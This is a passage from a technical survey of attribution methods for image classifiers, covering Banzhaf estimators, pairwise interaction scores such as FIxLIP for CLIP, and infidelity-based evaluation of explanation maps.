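Suppose the dog picture has 193 background patches, for 196 patches in all. The table gives the typical error in each patch's score after 3,920 runs, calculated from each estimator's variance. The last column is the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values (9² + 3² + 3² = 99).

| Estimator | Head | Half of body | Background patch | Relative squared error |
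|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Maximum Sample Reuse | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Kernel Banzhaf | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Monte Carlo sampling uses 3,860 of its 3,920 runs on background patches, which have no effect, and only 60 on the dog. Maximum Sample Reuse is far more accurate on the dog, but its total error is almost the same because its small errors on the 193 background patches add up. Kernel Banzhaf has the lowest total error, though a heatmap would still show faint speckles in the background, some of them negative.

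### What the guarantee promises

Liu and colleagues prove that Kernel Banzhaf needs a number of runs proportional to

n log(n/δ) + n/(δε)

to satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖φ̂ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

Here φ̂ is the estimated map, φ is the list of true Banzhaf values, and ‖φ‖² is the sum of its squares. The accuracy setting ε and the failure probability δ are for the user to choose. If both stay fixed, the number of runs grows roughly as n log n. The last factor depends on the picture:

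γ = ‖Aφ − b‖² / ‖Aφ‖²

A is the matrix with all 2ⁿ rows, and b lists the classifier's scores. γ therefore measures how much of b the best additive fit leaves unexplained, relative to how much it explains.

The corresponding guarantees for the older estimators limit the squared error to ε times the largest squared score of any version of the picture. To meet this limit, Monte Carlo sampling needs about n² log n runs and Maximum Sample Reuse needs about n log n. The newer estimator's theoretical advantage over Maximum Sample Reuse is therefore that its error depends on how badly an additive model fits the scores, rather than on how large the scores are.

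A picture whose patches act strongly in combination has a large γ. Keeping the relative error below r requires ε = r/γ, so the second term in the number of runs grows in proportion to γ. The earlier 49-patch picture, in which any one of ten patches is enough for the full score of 12, is an extreme case. A budget of 20n is 980 runs, or 490 pairs. The two scores in a pair differ only if one picture contains all ten sufficient patches and the other contains none, which happens on average once in 512 pairs. There is a 38 per cent chance that this never happens in 490 pairs and the estimated map is zero everywhere. If it happens once, the 39 irrelevant patches get scores of about 0.02 or −0.02, as large in magnitude as the true values of the ten patches that matter.

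However, γ reflects the average score as well as non-additivity, because the fit has no intercept and the average counts as unexplained. If 49 patches each add the same amount to the score, the game is perfectly additive, yet γ is 49. Kernel Banzhaf would still recover the values exactly from enough pairs. Liu and colleagues report a median γ of around 100 on the datasets small enough to check. At that value, guaranteeing a relative squared error of 0.01 would require setting ε to 0.0001, and so more than 10,000 runs per feature, up to a constant factor. Their experiments needed far fewer, so the guarantee is more useful for showing how the required number of runs grows than for choosing a budget.

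### The benchmark on tabular data

The experiments used eight tabular datasets, with features such as age or gene activity. The models were collections of decision trees, for which a fast algorithm computes the exact Banzhaf values. The table gives the median relative squared error over 50 trials with 20n runs each.

| Dataset | Features | Monte Carlo | Maximum Sample Reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
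| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Adult (income) | 14 | 0.0116 | 0.0482 | 0.0006 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| German credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.0000 |
| BRCA (breast cancer) | 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0533 | 0.0005 |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD (Android malware) | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

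Kernel Banzhaf has by far the lowest error on every dataset. None of these datasets contains images, though, and the Maximum Sample Reuse errors suggest they are an easy case. With 20n runs, the expected relative squared error of Maximum Sample Reuse is just under 0.05 for a perfectly additive game. This error rises in proportion to the total variance of the scores divided by the variance an additive fit explains. Most errors in the column are close to 0.05, so these models appear to be nearly additive, which is where a linear fit does best. The dog picture is less additive, and both estimators that reuse runs have larger errors on it.

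Liu and colleagues also tested small neural networks on four of the datasets and found the same advantage for Kernel Banzhaf. When they added random noise to the model's output, Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels, and Maximum Sample Reuse became about as accurate as the noise increased. Monte Carlo sampling was the least accurate, probably because each difference it uses contains the noise of two runs. But Monte Carlo sampling ranked the full set of features best, because many had values near zero and it estimates those especially well. Kernel Banzhaf ranked the top fifth of features as well as Monte Carlo sampling or better.

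### Estimates for image patches

There is little direct evidence on images. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) used Maximum Sample Reuse to make rough Banzhaf maps for photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with each photograph divided into 196 patches. They then trained a vision transformer to predict a map directly from the picture. Training on noisy maps can work if their errors average out to zero, because the network that best predicts the noisy maps then also best predicts the true ones. However, the network would also learn any systematic error in the maps.

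The trained network's Banzhaf maps were more accurate than the rough maps it was trained on. This improvement was harder to get than for Shapley values because the size of Banzhaf scores varies so much from picture to picture. For Shapley values, the trained network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 runs per picture, although its training maps used roughly a tenth as many. The approach is useful for mapping a whole collection of pictures, but it doesn't help much with a single one. The study also doesn't compare Kernel Banzhaf with competing estimators on images.

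### Fitting a cheap model first

Newer estimators replace the linear fit with a more flexible model, usually a collection of decision trees. They train it to predict the classifier's score from the list of visible patches, then compute the fitted model's Banzhaf values exactly, without running the classifier again.

This is possible because each leaf of a decision tree adds to the Banzhaf values in a simple way. Suppose a leaf predicts the score c when certain patches are present and others are missing, and its condition involves k patches in total. Each patch that must be present gets c/2^(k−1), and each patch that must be missing gets the negative of that. A small tree can represent the dog picture exactly. Its first leaf predicts 12 if the head is present, which gives A 12 points. Its second predicts 12 if the head is missing but both halves of the body are present, which gives B and C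 12/4 = 3 points each and gives A −3 points. The other leaves predict 0. The totals for A, B and C are (9, 3, 3).

With few runs, the tree may miss something. If it learns only the first leaf, its values are (12, 0, 0). *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* corrects such mistakes by applying Maximum Sample Reuse to the residuals, the differences between the classifier's scores and the cheap model's predictions:

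estimate of i = Banzhaf value of i in the cheap model + Maximum Sample Reuse estimate of i from the residuals

The only nonzero residual here is 12, for the picture that shows B and C without A. Over all eight pictures the correction is (−3, 3, 3), which restores (9, 3, 3). The correction is less noisy than ordinary Maximum Sample Reuse because the residuals are usually much smaller than the scores. But if the sampled runs never include the picture with B and C but not A, the correction is zero and the error remains.

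On tabular datasets with at least 30 features and 40n model runs, this method's Banzhaf estimates had an average relative squared error of 0.00006 with trees and 0.00015 with a linear model. The models tested were also collections of trees, which may have favoured the tree version.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to scores for groups of patches. Its method, ProxySHAP, fits the trees, computes the scores and adds the correction only where it is likely to help. For single Banzhaf values, the correction helped slightly, and only when there were few features. The paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, so one would normally use the trees alone for a 14 by 14 grid, which has 196 patches. Any error in the trees then remains in the estimate.

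The two papers also use the runs differently. The earlier method trains ten models, each on nine tenths of the runs, and corrects each with the remaining tenth, which keeps the estimates correct on average. Thies and colleagues found that splitting the runs once, into one part for fitting and another for correcting, was less accurate than using all of them for both. These results are compatible because a single split leaves fewer runs for each task, while the earlier method uses every run for both across its ten models.

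ProxySHAP's tests on image classifiers covered ResNet-18 with 14 regions, a vision transformer with 16 patches, and DINOv2, a larger pretrained vision model, with 16, 20 and 25 patches. These numbers are small because checking an estimate against the true value requires running the model on every masked version of the image, and 25 patches give 33.5 million versions. Across these and other kinds of data, ProxySHAP with trees almost always had the lowest error for the joint effects of two or three features, at both small and large budgets of model runs. For small budgets and many features, 2,000 shallow trees worked better than the default 100 deeper ones.

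Thies and colleagues also tested ProxySHAP on two versions of CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a caption, with about 60 to 72 image patches and pieces of text in total. With 1,000 to 100,000 model runs, ProxySHAP gave better insertion and deletion results than the linear fit in FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues' method. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

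These gains in estimating joint effects may not carry over to scores for individual features at the smallest budgets. In tests on Shapley values, the tree version of the earlier method was less accurate than KernelSHAP with few model runs, and it became more accurate than the linear methods only with larger samples.

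## Adding scores for pairs of patches when single scores fit badly

Running the classifier more times brings the estimated scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but even those usually leave an error. For the dog picture with coin-flip removals, the best fit with an intercept has a mean squared error of 9, which comes from patches acting in combination. Adding a score for each pair of patches lowers the error to 2.25.

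### What the leftover error measures

The derivation extends the one for Banzhaf values, but predicts the dog score itself, with +1/2 for a visible patch and −1/2 for a missing one. For each pair, multiplying the two patches' columns row by row gives a new column of +1/4s and −1/4s. It is orthogonal to every other column, so least squares fits its coefficient separately:

pair score of i and j = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻²) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

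The sum runs over all groups S of the other patches. The bracket is the effect of patch i when j is visible minus its effect when j is missing. This average is the Banzhaf interaction index. Marichal and Mathonet credit Hammer and Holzman with the fit for pairs, and Grabisch and colleagues with extending it to larger groups.

For A and B, the bracket is 12 − 12 − 0 + 0 = 0 when C is missing and 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12 when C is visible, so the pair score is their average, −6. By symmetry, A and C also get −6. For B and C, the bracket is 12 when A is missing and 0 when A is visible, so the pair score is +6.

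The squared entries in a pair column average 1/16, so each pair accounts for 36/16 = 2.25 of the variance, and the three pairs account for 6.75 of the leftover 9. The last 2.25 comes from the interaction among all three patches. Making the head visible changes the interaction between B and C from 12 to 0, a difference of −12. Squaring this difference and multiplying by 1/64, the weight for a group of three, gives 144/64 = 2.25.

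Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove the general rule. If each part is present independently with probability p, the error left by the best fit with groups of up to r parts is

Σ (p(1 − p))^|B| × (average interaction within B)²

where the sum runs over all groups B with more than r parts. The error left by single scores is therefore exactly the part of the variance that comes from interactions. The minimum infidelity, which allows no intercept, can be higher, but with coin-flip removals it too reaches zero only if the patches do not interact.

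Dividing the leftover error by the total variance shows how much patches interact. In the dog picture, single scores explain 73 per cent of the variance, pairs 20 per cent and the triple 7 per cent. In the 49-patch picture, where any one of ten patches is enough for the full score, the leftover error is only 0.14 because the score hardly ever changes. But single scores explain just 1 per cent of the variance there, and pairs add about 4 per cent. The rest comes from groups of three or more, so pair scores barely help when many patches can replace one another.

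In practice, one has to estimate the leftover error from a sample. Measuring it on the same pictures used to fit the scores makes it look too small. Ma and colleagues point out that using new pictures gives, on average, the true leftover error plus the error from fitting to a limited sample, so the interactions look too large.

In their own experiments, they removed combinations of 16 internal features of language models instead of image patches. Adding pair scores improved the predicted ranking of unseen combinations in all 18 settings, but the average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996 because single scores already did well. In a harder test, which added combinations of features to steer a model's answers, pair scores reduced the unexplained share of the variance from 0.64 to 0.39.

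### What the signs mean

A positive pair score means that two patches have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. B and C, the two halves of the body, are the clearest case, since without the head neither half helps the classifier on its own. A negative score means that the combined effect is smaller than that sum, as with the head and either half of the body, because half a body adds nothing once the head is visible.

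A pair score can be negative because of conflict as well as redundancy. In the cat picture with the red marker, the pair score of the cat and the marker is 10 − 12 − 4 + 0 = −6. This equals the pair score for the dog's head and half of its body, but here adding the marker to the visible cat lowers the classifier's score from 12 to 10. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which scores pairs of image patches and words, interprets a negative number as "conflict or redundancy". *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses a separate test for redundancy, in which each part alone must be nearly sufficient, and the two together must not score much higher than the stronger part or contradict it. The cat and the marker fail this test because the marker alone scores only 4, compared with 12 for the cat.

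A pair score can also be zero because interactions cancel. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players. In the picture version, the classifier gives 12 points if at least two of three patches are visible. Showing any two patches together adds 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects when the third is missing, and 12 points less when it is visible, so with coin flips every pair score is 0. Single scores leave an error of 9, as in the dog picture, but here adding pair scores does not reduce it.

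The patches with the highest single scores may form a poor set if their pair scores are negative. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of four handwritten digits, each picture labelled with the sum of its distinct digits. A picture of 7, 7, 2 and 1 is labelled 10. On an otherwise blank picture, each 7 scores 7 alone, but the second adds nothing to the first, so their pair score is −7.

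MoXI starts from a blank picture and repeatedly adds whichever patch raises the classifier's confidence most, which takes overlaps between patches into account. On ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly, showing only 4 per cent of the patches gave 90 per cent accuracy when MoXI chose them and 25 per cent when they were chosen by Shapley value. This comparison favours MoXI because it searches directly for sets that raise confidence on a mostly blank picture, while Shapley values average over pictures with all numbers of patches. Choosing the first eight patches of a 196-patch picture takes 1,540 runs of the classifier. MoXI finds a good set of patches but doesn't give a score for each interaction.

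### FIxLIP: pairs of patches and words

Some classifiers, such as CLIP, take their classes as text. CLIP uses one network to turn a picture into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a text, and it measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. To classify a picture, users write a short text for each class and pick the one most similar to the picture. These similarities are the class scores, so explaining a similarity explains a class score.

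FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, treats both the image patches and the words (or pieces of words) as players. It predicts the similarity when only the players in a set M are present:

v̂(M) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The first sum covers the players in M and the second covers the pairs in M. FIxLIP chooses the intercept e₀, the single scores and the pair scores to minimise

E[ (v(M) − v̂(M))² ]

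where M includes each player independently with probability p. This is the same least-squares problem as before, with an intercept and pairs added. The pair scores it finds are weighted Banzhaf interactions, the same averages as above with p in place of one half.

Changing p changes which interactions are largest in magnitude. In the dog picture, the pair scores are −12p for the head with either half of the body and 12(1 − p) for the two halves together. The table also gives the share of the variance that each fit explains.

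| p | A with B, A with C | B with C | Single scores explain | With pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −3.6 | 8.4 | 83% | 96% |
| 0.5 | −6 | 6 | 73% | 93% |
| 0.7 | −8.4 | 3.6 | 56% | 93% |
| 0.9 | −10.8 | 1.2 | 25% | 96% |

Single scores explain least at high p, where redundancy between patches has the largest effect. In this example, pair scores are therefore most useful at high p, where the picture is damaged least.

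The single scores eᵢ are not Banzhaf values. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) shows for coin-flip removals, only the coefficients of the largest groups in the fit match the Banzhaf interaction index. At p = 0.5, the full prediction for the dog picture is

−1.5 + 15A + 3B + 3C − 6AB − 6AC + 6BC

where each letter is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not. It misses the true score by 1.5 in all eight versions of the picture. The head's 15 is the predicted effect of showing it when the other patches are missing, while its Banzhaf value is 9.

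To save computation, FIxLIP samples image sets and text sets separately. CLIP processes the picture and the text independently, so 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked texts need only 1,000 runs of each network. Combining every picture with every text then gives a million similarities. These are less informative than a million independent samples, because each picture and each text appears 1,000 times. Baniecki and colleagues' bound guarantees only that the estimate of the prediction error is at least as precise as one from 500 independent samples. In their timings, separate sampling made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about 5 times faster. Separate sampling works because each player is included independently of the others, and it is unknown whether the Shapley weights can be split this way.

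### Results on captioned photographs

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on 1,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO, choosing those that CLIP rated most similar to their captions. They masked each photograph and caption at random and compared each method's predicted ranking of the similarities with the true ranking. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for the older methods, including GAME and Grad-ECLIP, which give single scores, and XCLIP, which scores only pairs of one patch and one word. FIxLIP did better whenever its p matched the p of the test, as expected, because it minimises the error on exactly such masks. Scores fitted at p = 0.7 predicted the masks at p = 0.3 much better than the reverse, which supports the choice of a higher p.

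Insertion and deletion scores need a new definition for pairs, because a player can belong to the best set of five but not the best set of six. This can't happen with single scores, where the best set of k players is the k highest, so each set contains the one before. FIxLIP searches for the sets with the highest and lowest predicted similarity at each size, using a greedy algorithm that may not find them. Baniecki and colleagues then plot the true similarity of both series of sets and measure the area between the two curves.

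FIxLIP had a larger area than the older methods, and it also found patches and words whose removal raised the similarity. Fits with p = 0.7 did better when up to half of the input was missing, and fits with p = 0.3 did better when more was missing. XCLIP did poorly even though it uses pairs. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to its lack of single scores and of pairs within the picture or within the text. FIxLIP was less accurate on a larger version of CLIP that splits the picture into 196 patches instead of 49.

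### A pointing game for pairs

The pointing game checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the labelled object. Baniecki and colleagues extended it to pairs by combining four ImageNet pictures into one, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and pairing it with a text that names one to four of the objects. For the word "cat", positive pair scores with patches in the cat's part of the picture count as correct, and so do negative scores with patches elsewhere. The result is the sum of the absolute values of the correct scores divided by the same sum for all scores. Each number below is an average over 500 inputs for the 49-patch CLIP.

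| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
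| FIxLIP, Shapley weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The large gaps on the right result mostly from the game's rules. A method without pair scores uses one heatmap for all the words. If that heatmap has no negative numbers, any score that counts as correct for "cat" counts as wrong for "banana", so the method cannot score above 1/2 with two objects, 1/3 with three or 1/4 with four. Grad-ECLIP is close to these limits, and maps with some negative scores can do a little better. Baniecki and colleagues reasonably call the game a sanity check.

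The column for one object is a fairer comparison, and FIxLIP scores 0.83 there against 0.70 for Shapley values. On the 196-patch CLIP, FIxLIP's best result for one object was 0.81, with p = 0.5, against 0.72 for Grad-ECLIP, the best single-score method. With p = 0.7 FIxLIP scored 0.75, so the best setting depends on the model. XCLIP scores highest in the game with two or more objects but did poorly on insertion and deletion, so a method can link words to the right parts of a picture without predicting well how the similarity changes.

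### The cost of pairs

A picture with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, so adding pair scores raises the number of unknowns in the fit from 197 (the single scores and an intercept) to 19,307. The fit needs at least one run of the classifier per unknown. At 20 runs per unknown, one picture would take half an hour instead of 18 seconds. For the same number of runs, the least-squares calculation also takes nearly 10,000 times as long, because its running time grows with the square of the number of unknowns. ProxySHAP avoids this large fit by using decision trees.

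Adding a 30-word text to the 196 patches raises the number of pairs to 25,425. To reduce this number, FIxLIP can either score only the 5,880 pairs of one patch and one word, or keep the 72 patches and words with the largest single scores, ignoring signs, and fit their 2,556 pairs. The second option can discard patches or words that have small single scores but large pair scores. For example, at p = 0.7, the red marker in the cat picture has a weighted Banzhaf value of only −0.2, because its positive and negative effects nearly cancel, but its pair score with the cat is −6.

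Thousands of pair scores are also hard to display. Baniecki and colleagues draw the strongest ones as coloured lines, or let the user select one patch or word and see a heatmap of its pair scores. These displays can reveal links that a single map would not show. In one example, the strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch showing the written word "dollar", which suggests CLIP matched the spelling instead of the object. But a user has to know which word or patch to select for the heatmap, and they leave for future work the question of how well people understand these displays.

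The pair scores can be folded back into an ordinary map by giving each patch its single score plus p times the sum of its pair scores. The dog's head then gets 15 + ½(−6 − 6) = 9, and each half of the body gets 3 + ½(−6 + 6) = 3. This is the Banzhaf map again, and its error with the best intercept is again 9. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the best fit with pairs has the same weighted Banzhaf values as the original model, so folding always returns the weighted Banzhaf map when the fit is computed exactly. When the fit is estimated from samples, including pairs can reduce the sampling error in the folded map, but the map still can't show how patches interact. For example, patch B's score of 3 doesn't show that B is redundant when the head is present and raises the model's output only alongside C when the head is absent.

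## What a low infidelity score shows and what it leaves out

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two maps was below 0.5. Instead of picking one method, one can mix the maps and let infidelity decide how much each contributes. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, give each of k maps a weight and add them up:

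φ = ω₁φ₁ + … + ω_kφ_k

No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1. Under these conditions they choose the weights that minimise

E[ (z·φ − g(z))² ]

The maps stay fixed, so infidelity is a quadratic function of only the k weights. With seven maps, finding the weights took 0.7 to 1.5 seconds per picture.

Two crude maps of the dog picture are (12, 0, 0), which credits only the head, and (0, 6, 6), which credits only the body. When a coin flip decides whether to remove each patch, their infidelities are 18 and 36. The mixture with the lowest infidelity gives two thirds of the weight to the first map and one third to the second, which produces (8, 2, 2) with an infidelity of 12. Its entries are also the Shapley values. No mixture can reach the lowest possible infidelity of 11.25, because both maps, and therefore all their mixtures, add up to 12, while the map with the lowest infidelity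 adds up to 10.5.

Decker and colleagues prove where the gain comes from:

infidelity of the mixture = Σ ωᵢ × infidelity of φᵢ − Σ ωᵢ × E[ (z·φᵢ − z·φ)² ]

The first sum is the weighted average of the separate infidelities, here 24. The second measures how far each map's predictions are from the mixture's, here 12. Mixing therefore helps most when the maps have different errors, and it can't correct an error they all share, such as missing the dog's black nose.

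Decker and colleagues tested this with seven attribution methods, five networks and 500 ImageNet pictures. Each removal blurred a random 20 per cent of the picture. They used 50 removals to choose each picture's weights and 200 new ones to measure the infidelity.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average of the maps | Optimised mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
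| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The mixture beats the best single method by 7 to 13 per cent. The gain is modest, but using the mixture doesn't require knowing in advance which method is best, and the best method differed between networks. The weights also varied widely from picture to picture, covering almost the whole range from 0 to 1 for many methods. A few methods are enough. In a smaller test on ResNet-18, going from two methods to three cut the infidelity from 2.69 to 2.46, and adding four more cut it only to 2.43.

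### New removals and new kinds of removal

The 200 new removals guard against overfitting, which happens when a map matches the sampled removals by luck and predicts others badly. Seven weights leave little room for this. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, weights chosen from m removals give an infidelity within

C √(4 log(16k/δ) / m)

of the best possible mixture's, where C is a constant that depends on the maps and the removals. Four times as many removals halve this margin, and adding more maps barely widens it. A map with 196 free patch scores is far more exposed, since it can usually fit 50 removals perfectly and still be wrong about the next one.

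Drawing new removals by the same rule does not test how much the result depends on that rule. The map (8, 4, −4) fits the windows AB and BC exactly. If the rule only ever removes AB or BC, the infidelity stays at zero however many samples are drawn. With coin-flip removals, the same map has an infidelity of 22. The next table gives the infidelity of three maps of the dog picture under three rules.

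| Map | One patch at a time | Coin flip for each patch | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 54 | 144 |
| (7.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 20.25 | 11.25 | 2.25 |
| (8, 2, 2) | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Each rule has a different winner, and no amount of sampling within one column would reveal the others.

For the chosen rule, a low infidelity limits how often large prediction errors can occur. If its square root is s, at most a quarter of the removals can have an error of 2s or more, because otherwise the average squared error would be higher. For the map (7.5, 1.5, 1.5), 2s is 6.7 points, and only one of the eight equally likely removals has a larger error. In that case, only the head is removed, and the map predicts a fall of 7.5 but there is no fall. The average is little help to a user who cares about that particular removal.

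Decker and colleagues partly checked how much the choice of rule matters. They kept the weights chosen with blurring and measured infidelity on ResNet-18 with two other replacements. The mixture scored 2.82 with zeros and 2.78 with the picture's average colour, against 3.14 and 3.10 for the best single methods. The mixture kept its advantage with both replacements, but the removals still covered random regions, so the test doesn't show whether the advantage would hold when removing, for example, single patches or large connected blocks.

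The single methods were less stable. With blurring, SmoothGrad had a lower infidelity than integrated gradients on ResNet-18, 2.92 against 3.37. With zeros, it had a higher one, 3.61 against 3.14. The labels may have been swapped, since the two sets of numbers mirror each other closely, but a real reversal would not be surprising.

### Rescaling and the size of the output change

Before mixing the maps, Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide by the largest one, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. Such numbers are no longer in units of class score. To compare them fairly, they adopt Yeh and colleagues' rescaling by the best-fitting constant β. Writing p for the map's prediction z·φ, and substituting the best β into the formula, gives

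rescaled infidelity = E[g²] × (1 − r²), where r = E[p g] / √(E[p²] E[g²])

r is like a correlation, but computed without first subtracting the averages. It lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the pattern of the predictions, not on their overall size. For the Shapley values of the dog picture under coin flips, E[g²] is 54 and r² is 0.79, so the rescaled infidelity is 11.33.

The other factor, E[g²], is the average squared change in the classifier's output and does not depend on the map. Doubling all of a network's raw scores would leave every predicted class the same but multiply every infidelity by four, so raw infidelity values from different networks cannot be compared. The mixture's infidelity was 2.595 on ResNet-18 and 0.335 on DeiT, but the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual changes was higher on ResNet-18 (0.48) than on DeiT (0.37).

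Infidelity can also differ widely between datasets when the correlations are similar. With ResNet-18, the mixture had an infidelity of 10.66 on microscope images of blood cells and 0.28 on images of skin lesions, but the correlations were 0.47 and 0.43.

The size of the output change also varies between pictures. If the output changes ten times as much on one picture as on another, the first picture counts a hundred times as much in an average of raw infidelities. Dividing each infidelity by E[g²] corrects for this and gives the share of the squared change that the map fails to predict, which is 0.21 for the dog's Shapley values.

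Infidelity ratios between methods tested on the same network and pictures are safer to use than raw values. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) compares methods this way. One of its methods changes the picture in a few small steps that strengthen a class, then uses the total change as the map. Following a smoothed signal instead of the gradient cut this method's average infidelity by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5 on three networks. The paper also reports four other measures of accuracy, stability and location. Across all its methods, the smoothed signal did better in 46 of 60 comparisons, so a gain on one measure did not always come with a gain on the rest.

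Rescaling already removes the penalty for reversing every sign in a map, and taking absolute values first discards more information about sign. Removing the red marker from the cat picture raises the cat score by 2 points, so the marker's contribution is negative. A map of absolute values can only show that contribution as positive, and combining such maps with positive weights cannot restore the sign.

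### Agreement with other measures

If infidelity, deletion and insertion all measured how well a map reflects the classifier, their scores should mostly agree. In 2022 Gevaert and colleagues compared a range of measures on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. Most pairs of different measures had low rank correlations, and the researchers list infidelity among those that seem to capture something different from the rest. Changing only what replaces the hidden pixels within one measure usually made less difference. On ImageNet, deletion scores using the average colour correlated at 0.87 with those using blurring, but insertion scores using the average colour correlated at only 0.54 with those using random noise.

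The measures disagree partly because they depend on different parts of a map. Deletion in this benchmark removed at most 15 per cent of the pixels, so it depended on the highest scores, while infidelity depends on all of them. The comparison may also exaggerate the disagreement. The correlations are calculated across pictures, and a picture can have high infidelity simply because the classifier's output for it changes a lot.

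Decker and colleagues' results show more directly that a map with low infidelity can do worse on another test. They removed the highest-scored pixels first, filled the gaps with noisy values interpolated from the surroundings, and measured how far ResNet-18's output for the correct class fell, with a larger fall being better. Averaged over removals of 10 to 90 per cent of the picture, the fall was 9.50 for the lowest-infidelity mixture of maps, 9.57 for the plain average of the maps, and 9.84 for VarGrad, which scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies under noise. The largest fall, 10.37, came from a mixture whose weights were chosen only to make the map stable.

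Infidelity measures whether a map assigns the right amounts to random regions, while the deletion score depends on whether it puts the most important parts of the image in the right order. Both results can be correct, but a low infidelity is poor grounds for expecting a good deletion score. A map can also have a low infidelity without responding to the image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, maps that were the same for every image had a lower infidelity than three gradient methods.

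### Whether altered pictures are a fair test

A map with low infidelity predicts how the network responds to the altered pictures, including any response to black squares. This holds even when the altered pictures look like nothing the network saw in training, which is the most common objection to removal-based measures. A map that credits the healthy tissue in Sridhar and colleagues' brain scan correctly predicts that blacking it out lowers the "tumor" score, but this doesn't mean that the healthy tissue contains evidence of a tumour.

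One response is to remove patches instead of painting over them. In a vision transformer, patches exchange information through a step called attention, and software can block chosen patches from that step. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compares this with three fills: the lowest intensity in the scan, a black value and a white value, the last two outside the range of the test scans. Infidelity requires only the network's output, so g(z) can be computed with patches blocked instead of painted over. But the technique requires a transformer, and a network trained only on complete pictures may still respond strangely when patches are missing.

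Picard and colleagues propose building a separate replacement image for each network. They search for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that only the last layer's constant terms contribute to the class scores. To keep the image natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency to its dataset average. In their tests, this replacement removed information more effectively than the fixed ones and stayed closer to the training images. However, the search may not find the best image, and two networks would get different replacements, which makes them harder to compare.

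Using a generative model to replace parts of an image can affect the result. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. The generative model would replace the snow with more snow, so the evidence would stay in the picture. It would also replace the dog with snow, which would strengthen the evidence.

#### How the replacement can favour a method

Picard and colleagues prove that even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the method with the best deletion score depends on how pixels are removed. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are among the best when removed pixels become zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are among the best when removal means adding random noise.

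Which pixel matters more depends on how the image is perturbed. In a linear model, suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.2 and weights 1 and 3. Setting each pixel to zero changes the output by 0.9 and 0.6, so the first matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to each pixel changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, whatever the pixels' original values, so the second matters more.

Infidelity avoids this contradiction if the map holds rates per unit of brightness. The rates (1, 3) predict the effect of both changes exactly, so their infidelity is zero with either replacement. The contradiction returns if the map holds contributions, as patch maps do, because a contribution is the rate multiplied by the distance to the replacement. With deep networks, the contradiction affects both kinds of map because the rates change from one picture to the next.

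#### Replacing pixels with misleading ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, try to reduce the bias from masking by taking the new pixels from an adversarial copy of the picture. The copy contains small changes chosen to make the network fail, and replacing the whole picture with it lowers accuracy to about chance. They replace the highest-scored pixels first, then repeat the test on the original picture starting with the lowest-scored pixels, and compare the losses in accuracy. A random map should produce no gap between the two losses.

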